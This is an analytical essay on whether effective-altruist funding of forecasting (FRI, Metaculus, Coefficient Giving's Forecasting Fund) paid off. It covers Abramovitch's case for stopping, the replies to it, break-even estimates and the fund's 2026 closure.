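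Abramovitch thinks *AI 2027* will damage the cause of AI safety. He expects its boldest predictions to fail even with twice as much time, and people who warned about AI to lose credibility as a result. One of those predictions is that robots will have filled large parts of the oceans by early 2030. Abramovitch offered to bet that robots would occupy less than 20% of the oceans by the end of 2032. Lifland thought Abramovitch would probably win, but gave him about a one-third chance of losing.

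Lifland also worried about losing credibility, but he had been pleasantly surprised so far. Most readers seemed to understand that the scenario was not a confident prediction of a date. Some had told the authors they took it more seriously because events had followed it more closely than these readers had expected. Abramovitch replied that the scenario makes no meaningful predictions before the end of 2026, so it was too early for either side to claim success.

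### Scenarios against pooled numbers

Lifland thinks this sort of work is more valuable than pooling quick probabilities from many people. He would include Open Philanthropy's long reports on when powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it could be. He thinks their main benefit is new ways of thinking about the problem, and that any final number is a small part of that benefit. He changed his own work for that reason. He had earlier called the visible effect per dollar of Metaculus and INFER "underwhelming", though he allowed that they might have had some private influence.

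As a co-author of *AI 2027* he has an interest in this view, but the public record mostly supports him on influence. Readers argue about the scenario's mechanisms in a way they don't argue about a median forecast. It is much harder to say whether the influence was good. Forecasters can score a 14% forecast about a coding test within months, but a scenario can get its dates wrong and still be right about the danger, so its supporters and critics can easily disagree about whether events bore it out.

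Rosenberg accepts part of the point. He thinks forecasts work best alongside detailed research that explains the arguments behind them, ideally by several experts who disagree. His example is work on biological risk by Luca Righetti, an FRI adviser who co-wrote the panel study. In *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti thanks FRI for helping to run a forecasting survey for the report. With the report and the survey, a policymaker can see which step in the argument produces the risk and whether other specialists accept it. FRI is looking for ways to produce more such research, because on most topics it doesn't yet exist.

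Lifland helps to run yearly AI surveys to show people whether AI is advancing faster than they expected and who forecasts it well. He does not intend the surveys to guide important decisions directly. He has seen people refer to Epoch's analysis of the first round a few times, but says it is unclear how much good the surveys have done. Setting up the 2026 survey took him 18 hours, and he guesses that others spent between 20 and 60 hours in total. Even for that amount of work, he considered running the survey again a borderline decision.

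## What the money bought

Few of the documented cases show a forecast changing a decision. The grants may still have been worth making, because a cheap forecast can justify its cost if it occasionally redirects a large budget. In April 2026 Marcus Abramovitch, once the top-ranked forecaster on the website Manifold, argued that donors had waited long enough and should stop funding forecasting.

### How much funders spent

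In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, Abramovitch estimates that the effective altruism movement has spent "near $100M" on forecasting, a figure he says he added up from Coefficient Giving's grant spreadsheets. In late 2025, Open Philanthropy's website listed 31 forecasting grants worth more than $44 million in total. Some of the difference may come from other donors and from grants by Open Philanthropy's other teams. Abramovitch also includes investments in Manifold, which might earn the money back, and grants for tools such as Squiggle, a programming language for making estimates.

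Open Philanthropy gave Metaculus $5.5 million in 2022. It also recommended two grants to FRI, totalling $10.08 million over three years, to advance the science of forecasting and make forecasts more relevant to policy. With the $1.07 million for an expert panel on AI, FRI's total is about $11.2 million, plus some support in December 2022. Abramovitch wrote that FRI had received tens of millions, which looks too high unless it has had other large grants.

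Abramovitch also wrote that the Swift Centre and the Good Judgment Project had received millions. James Newport, the Swift Centre's director, replied that his organisation had not, and that it earned most of its income from clients who wanted forecasts to inform their decisions. Abramovitch agreed to correct the post.

Another commenter said Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund had granted $15.9 million in 2025. If so, the fund's last full year accounted for roughly a third of the funder's listed total. A third commenter guessed that donors concerned with AI and the long-term future spend about $10 million a year on forecasting, and thought the total was that high only if it included *AI 2027* and the testing organisation METR. The estimates differ partly because people disagree about what counts as forecasting.

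Abramovitch estimates that, besides the grant money, people in the movement have spent thousands of person-years on forecasting, much of that time on Manifold. Two thousand person-years is about 4 million hours, or 400 hours each for 10,000 people. At $50 an hour, those hours would be worth $200 million, twice his figure for the grants. Nobody has counted the hours, and many of them probably replaced television or board games rather than useful work.

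### The argument for stopping

Abramovitch's argument has four steps.

1. A funder should start with a problem and then look for the best tool. Supporters of forecasting start with the tool, as supporters of cryptocurrency did, and look for problems it might solve.
2. Donors have now spent so much on forecasting that they should be able to see results.
3. Other causes can show theirs. He mentions hundreds of millions of hens out of cages, about 200,000 lives saved by the Against Malaria Foundation, and laws on AI that have passed or nearly passed. He knows of hardly any case in which a forecast led to a demonstrably better decision about a goal that donors care about.
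4. Hits-based giving means paying for long shots because one great success can make up for many failures. It justified the first grants, but it also requires funders to stop when the success doesn't come.

He thinks donors keep funding forecasting because it has become part of the movement's culture. It is fun, it rewards people for being right when others are wrong, and it feels like useful work. This may explain why the grants continued, but forecasting could still be useful.

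Even people who like forecasting share part of Abramovitch's criticism. Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, ran an essay prize on the question "How can we leverage forecasting into better decisions?", which is almost exactly the kind of question Abramovitch objects to. In *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*, the organiser disagreed with Abramovitch's conclusion but wrote that, despite the movement's investment, "it sure doesn't seem like we're using them to make better decisions".

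A reader of *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* replied on the LessWrong forum that tools built without a specific problem in mind almost never succeed, but that having one half-built when a problem arises saves years. Steam engines and light bulbs failed for decades before they worked. This is a reason to maintain some forecasting expertise, but a weaker reason to spend $15.9 million a year on it, because the same could be true of many other unfinished tools.

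### Young, diffuse and confidential

The replies to the second and third steps give three reasons why a useful field might have few results to show. One is that the field is young. A grantmaker at Founders Pledge thinks it is too early to know whether the work has been useful. Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, says the early research was largely academic and most efforts to serve decision-makers directly began in the last few years. FRI had been operating for a little over three years. The field's youth is a fair defence of FRI but a weaker defence of the platforms, since Open Philanthropy has made forecasting grants since 2015.

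Another reason is that the benefits may be spread thinly over many people. Rosenberg would compare FRI with Our World in Data, a website that publishes global statistics, or with think tanks such as GovAI. Nobody can identify families that Our World in Data lifted out of poverty, but few people would call it useless. The comparison gives funders a more suitable standard, but it doesn't show that forecasting meets it. Rosenberg says he has been disappointed by most attempts to evaluate such organisations and would like FRI to do better. A funder could start by comparing what FRI and a think tank of similar size spend per government report that relies on their work.

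The last reason is that much of the evidence is confidential. Rosenberg says FRI has mainly given its case studies to its funders, who judge for themselves what the work was worth. So Coefficient Giving has probably seen more evidence than Abramovitch has.

An example with invented numbers shows how much these replies matter. Suppose a funder gives forecasting a 30% chance of succeeding, and expects a successful field to produce one clear public case of a better decision about every ten years. After ten years without such a case, she should lower her estimate to 13%. But if the serious attempt began only three years ago, and half of all successes stay confidential, she should lower it only to 27%. If another round of grants costs $20 million and success would be worth $100 million, the grants are worth making only if the chance of success is above 20%. She would stop at 13% and continue at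 27%.

In the second case, her estimate would fall below 20% only after another eight years without a public success. Confidentiality can therefore keep a failing programme going for a long time, unless someone independent examines the private evidence.

### Would the money have bought bed nets?

Another commenter objected to the comparison with hens and malaria. Most forecasting grants come from money that donors have set aside for AI and long-term risks, the commenter argued, so ending them would not free money for bed nets. The commenter saw Abramovitch's argument as a criticism of long-term giving as a whole, which should therefore address its premises, such as its view of how much future generations matter.

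The opportunity cost of the grants depends on where the money would otherwise have gone. If malaria nets save a life for about $5,000, the $15.9 million could have saved about 3,200 lives. If the money would have stayed in AI safety, the grants displaced other AI safety work. Coefficient Giving funds both causes, and in 2026 it announced its largest grant ever, $276 million (co-funded with GiveWell) for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Its leaders could in principle move money between the two, but a programme officer with an AI budget probably can't.

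A critic pointed out that Rosenberg's reply contained little besides arguments about AI, and concluded that FRI should have to compete with everything else in the AI safety budget. Rosenberg broadly agreed. He said that most of FRI's funding had gone to work on AI or to automating forecasting research, and that measuring AI deserves a place alongside technical research and governance. By that standard, FRI's forecasts have to do more good than another team of safety researchers would.

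### How much better would decisions have to be?

The break-even improvement is the percentage by which forecasts must improve the spending they inform in order to repay their cost.

Break-even improvement = cost ÷ (spending × share informed)

Coefficient Giving says it directed over $1 billion in 2025. If forecasts informed all of that, $15.9 million of forecasting grants would pay for themselves by making the money do 1.6% more good. If forecasts informed a tenth of it, or $100 million, they would have to make that money do about 16% more good. FRI's two grants, also in the table, come to $3.36 million a year.

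| Yearly cost | Forecasts inform all $1 billion | A tenth | A hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Fund, $15.9 million | 1.6% | 16% | 159% |
| FRI's two grants, $3.4 million | 0.3% | 3.4% | 34% |

The first column is an upper limit that forecasts could hardly reach, because most of them are about AI and would be little help in deciding how many nets to send to Congo. In the last column, the Forecasting Fund's grants would be worth their cost only if the money that forecasts informed did more than two and a half times as much good as before.

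These percentages are averages over all the informed spending, including grants that the forecasts didn't change. Suppose forecasts inform $100 million of grants and redirect $20 million of that money. For the overall gain to be 16%, the redirected money must do about 80% more good in its new use. That is possible if the old grants were nearly worthless. It is less likely if the choice was between two good projects, which is when grantmakers are most likely to be unsure and want a forecast.

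Nobody outside Coefficient Giving knows what share of its spending is informed by forecasts, and the staff may not know either. Grant officers record their own predictions, but these records do not show how often the officers saw someone else's forecast before deciding. Finding out how much forecasts improved the grants is even harder, because that depends on what the officers would otherwise have funded and how much good that would have done.

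The formula may also be too strict, because Coefficient Giving is not the only user. FRI advises governments and AI companies, and a forecast can remain useful for several years. An economist behind the Social Science Prediction Platform suggested pooling what forecasters know about confidential projects and estimating their value. The economist was confident that organisations and governments that together spend over $100 billion a year were interested in forecasts, but expected the vast majority to do nothing substantial with them. If forecasts informed 1% of that spending and made it 1.6% more effective, the gain would be about $16 million, enough to cover the Forecasting Fund's grants for 2025.

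Abramovitch replied that he distrusts arguments that multiply a small percentage by a big number, because people are bad at estimating small percentages. The economist answered that the 1% was a share of spending, which someone could track, rather than a probability. This is a good answer if someone does track it. Until then, a forecaster can just as easily choose 0.01% as 1%, which makes the gain a hundredth of the size.

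Counting successes one at a time avoids this problem. An earlier example credited the XPT with $500,000 of value, using generous but possible assumptions about its influence on Open Philanthropy's call for harder AI tests. FRI would need about 20 successes of that size, or nearly seven a year, to justify its $10.08 million. A single change to a large AI company's safety policy could be worth more than all 20 combined, if the change was real and improved the policy.

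### Four things the grants paid for

The grants behind these averages differ greatly. The Founders Pledge grantmaker divides forecasting grants into four kinds and thinks people too often confuse them. Coefficient Giving similarly describes its own grants as paying for platforms and tools, research on methods, tournaments, and projects that promote the use of forecasts in high-stakes decisions.

| Kind of work | Example | Who else might pay |
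|---|---|---|
| Research on accuracy | FRI's studies of methods | Universities and science agencies |
| Platforms | Metaculus | Traders, for popular questions |
| Adoption inside institutions | The forecasting practice at a security think tank | The institutions themselves |
| Public information | The LEAP surveys | Few, since anyone can read the results |

Research on accuracy has the clearest results. When Abramovitch wrote that you could learn more by asking three smart people than from a crowd, the same economist replied that even five forecasts capture much of the benefit of averaging, and ten capture more. That knowledge came from funded research and remains useful, so the early grants may well have been a good purchase. But that is a poor reason to keep paying for smaller refinements, and the economist accepted that funders could perhaps stop funding work on this effect, since it is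 already well known.

A harder objection to funding platforms is that private investors now pay for them. Abramovitch says that the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket have each raised billions of dollars, and that yearly trading on such markets is around $500 billion. Much of that trading is on basketball and on the Bitcoin price over the next five minutes. Newport would spend hundreds of thousands of dollars to keep core sites such as Metaculus running as a public good, and expects commercial markets to meet most of the need eventually.

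Commercial markets are bad at distant questions, as Abramovitch notes, because traders must lock up their money until the question is resolved. Suppose a contract will pay a dollar in ten years if an event happens, and everyone agrees the chance is 90%. If traders could earn 5% a year elsewhere, they would pay only about 55 cents, and an observer would read the price as a 55% chance. This is a reason for a donor to pay forecasters directly to answer selected distant questions.

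One participant in the debate often posts questions on Metaculus because he wants the answers. The results tend not to change his mind because few people forecast on his questions. He would learn something if a donor paid for more forecasts, but he also says he wouldn't pay for them himself.

Some participants thought that prediction markets do serious harm through gambling. One of them, a forecaster at the Swift Centre, was unsure whether the markets do more good than harm but was more confident that they have some use. Donors bear little responsibility for most of this harm, because the large betting companies raised their money from investors and Metaculus doesn't take bets. Donors might bear some responsibility if their support helped make betting on the news respectable.

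### Did funders neglect adoption?

Newport thinks the money went to the wrong kinds of work. In *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers* (2026), he describes watching funders put tens of millions of dollars into platforms and into long reports that hardly any decision-maker reads. When he asked dozens of policy officials about the reports, most laughed and said they had no time to read them. Others asked him what the platforms were.

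His main example comes from his own work. A couple of years earlier, he says, the Bank of England and the team that trains Britain's 50,000 policy officials had both wanted forecasting workshops. He could not find a funder to pay for the workshops or to support him for the six months he would need to get through the institutions' purchasing procedures. A year later he helped the Swift Centre with a research grant to find out why officials don't use forecasting, although he believed he already knew the reasons and had partly overcome them.

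Newport admits that he may sound resentful. His example consists of interest from two institutions and one refusal to pay, and a training team's interest doesn't show that policy would improve. But the test he wanted to run would have been cheap. If six months' support had cost $100,000, it would have been 1% of FRI's two grants combined. Training 500 officials would have cost $200 each, and the organisers could have trained half of them first and compared the two groups' advice.

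The terms of the Forecasting Fund's last call for proposals give him some support. Coefficient Giving said it would judge bids for AI tools partly by how much the tools could improve high-stakes decisions. It listed seven signs of a strong bid and named the two that a successful bid could most easily lack. One of those two was that the applicants had worked with high-stakes decision-makers or could show that such people wanted the tool. Not requiring this may be sensible for early research, but it allowed a team to win up to about $1 million for a decision-making tool without showing that any decision-maker wanted it.

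Funders did put some money into adoption. It was one of the Forecasting Fund's four kinds of work, and Founders Pledge paid for the practice at the think tank. More money might not have helped. Czech Priorities spent months working with officials who had volunteered, and only a handful acted on the forecasts. Newport's complaint is a good reason to pay for a few careful trials of adoption, but a weaker reason to move most of the budget into it.

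### Do customers want forecasts?

Abramovitch judges forecasting partly by what people choose to pay for, and the Founders Pledge grantmaker adds that good human forecasters would be paid much more if their work were that useful. Mohamed Elrashid applies a similar test to companies in *Good Forecasts, Bad Products*, which won first place for forecasting in Manifund's essay prize. Aaru, which builds artificial populations to predict how people will behave, raised $50 million in December 2025. Simile, which simulates organisations with AI agents, raised $100 million in February 2026. Mantic, which sells probabilities, raised $4 million in the fifteen-month period that included both rounds.

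Elrashid thinks all three companies sell to the same customer, someone who wants an organised picture of the future. Simile presents its simulations as tools for making decisions rather than as predictions. The pharmacy chain CVS, for example, used them to study where to place products on the shelves of 9,000 stores. A manager there can choose the best layout from a list, whereas a manager who is given a probability may have no options to choose between.

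The funding gap has narrowed since Elrashid wrote. CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026) reported in September that Mantic had beaten every human contestant in that summer's Metaculus Cup and had raised new funding from investors including Microsoft's venture fund. The two simulation companies had raised about 37 times as much as Mantic in Elrashid's comparison and about five times as much after the new investment, not counting any later funding of their own.

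Investments show what investors expect customers to buy, not whether customers then make better decisions. A simulation of a store could be quite wrong and still sell well. One of Mantic's investors said hedge funds and trading firms were particularly eager for its forecasts because they could make money from them immediately. This fits the Founders Pledge grantmaker's view that finance is the exception. Trading on forecasts does little for a donor who cares about epidemics, since much of what one trader gains another loses.

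The market test also undervalues public information. A company will not pay for a survey that its rivals can read free, and a ministry may benefit from a forecast it has no budget to buy. Rosenberg's example is the effect of AI on the economy. Economists have great influence over policy on this, and some AI researchers think the economists are badly wrong about the next few years. With a record of what each group predicted, governments would know whom to trust before they spend many billions of dollars on the problem. No single customer has a strong reason to pay for that record, but it would be of little use if officials kept consulting the same economists regardless of the results.

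Mantic's later success also complicates the case against grants for platforms and tools. Open Philanthropy had named Mantic and Metaculus among the projects it supported. Its support may have helped a useful company through the years when investors were cautious, or investors might have funded Mantic anyway.

### The end of the Forecasting Fund

Coefficient Giving announced on 25 February 2026 that it was winding down the Forecasting Fund, less than three weeks after the fund's last call for proposals closed. It had planned to grant $8–10 million through that call, but told applicants it would fund fewer projects than announced. The fund became inactive on 30 March, about two years after Open Philanthropy made forecasting a separate area of its work.

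Coefficient Giving did not give a reason in either notice. Abramovitch welcomed the closure, but he published his essay afterwards, so it could not have been a cause. The organisation was not short of money, since 2025 had been its largest year and it planned to grow further. Possible explanations include disappointment with the results and a wish to have the AI team judge forecasting grants about AI.

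The closure changed who decides on forecasting grants more clearly than it changed what Coefficient Giving will fund. The funder says it still makes key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. Eleven days before the forecasting fund became inactive, CSDE, a University of Washington research centre, posted *Funding for Programs and Events on Global Catastrophic Risk* (2026), a notice that lists forecasting among the subjects for which Coefficient Giving would fund courses and conferences. One commenter thought the change would make the grants more useful, since forecasting would now have to meet the same criteria as a fund's other grants. An officer choosing between a forecasting panel and a team of safety researchers does have to consider what the panel's forecasts would change.

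Another donor, EA Funds, makes grants from pooled donations. It is closing its Long-Term Future Fund and opening a Transformative AI Fund, which will focus on AI safety and governance but also support forecasting.

The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), the small group that developed Squiggle, is moving into maintenance after about seven years. Its founder is leaving to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind, having judged that more valuable than continuing. The founder also mentioned tight computing budgets and the possibility that powerful AI will arrive soon. QURI has enough money to keep its main software running for at least four years but will do no new research. The founder said raising money had been hard even though QURI mostly asked for much less than $1 million a year, and that two funders interested in such work, one of them the Forecasting Fund, had closed fairly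 quickly.

Abramovitch expects Coefficient Giving to keep making at least $5 million in forecasting grants in 2026 or 2027, which could be less than a third of the 2025 total. If forecasts cost $5 million a year and informed a tenth of a $1 billion budget, they would have to improve that $100 million of spending by 5% to repay their cost.
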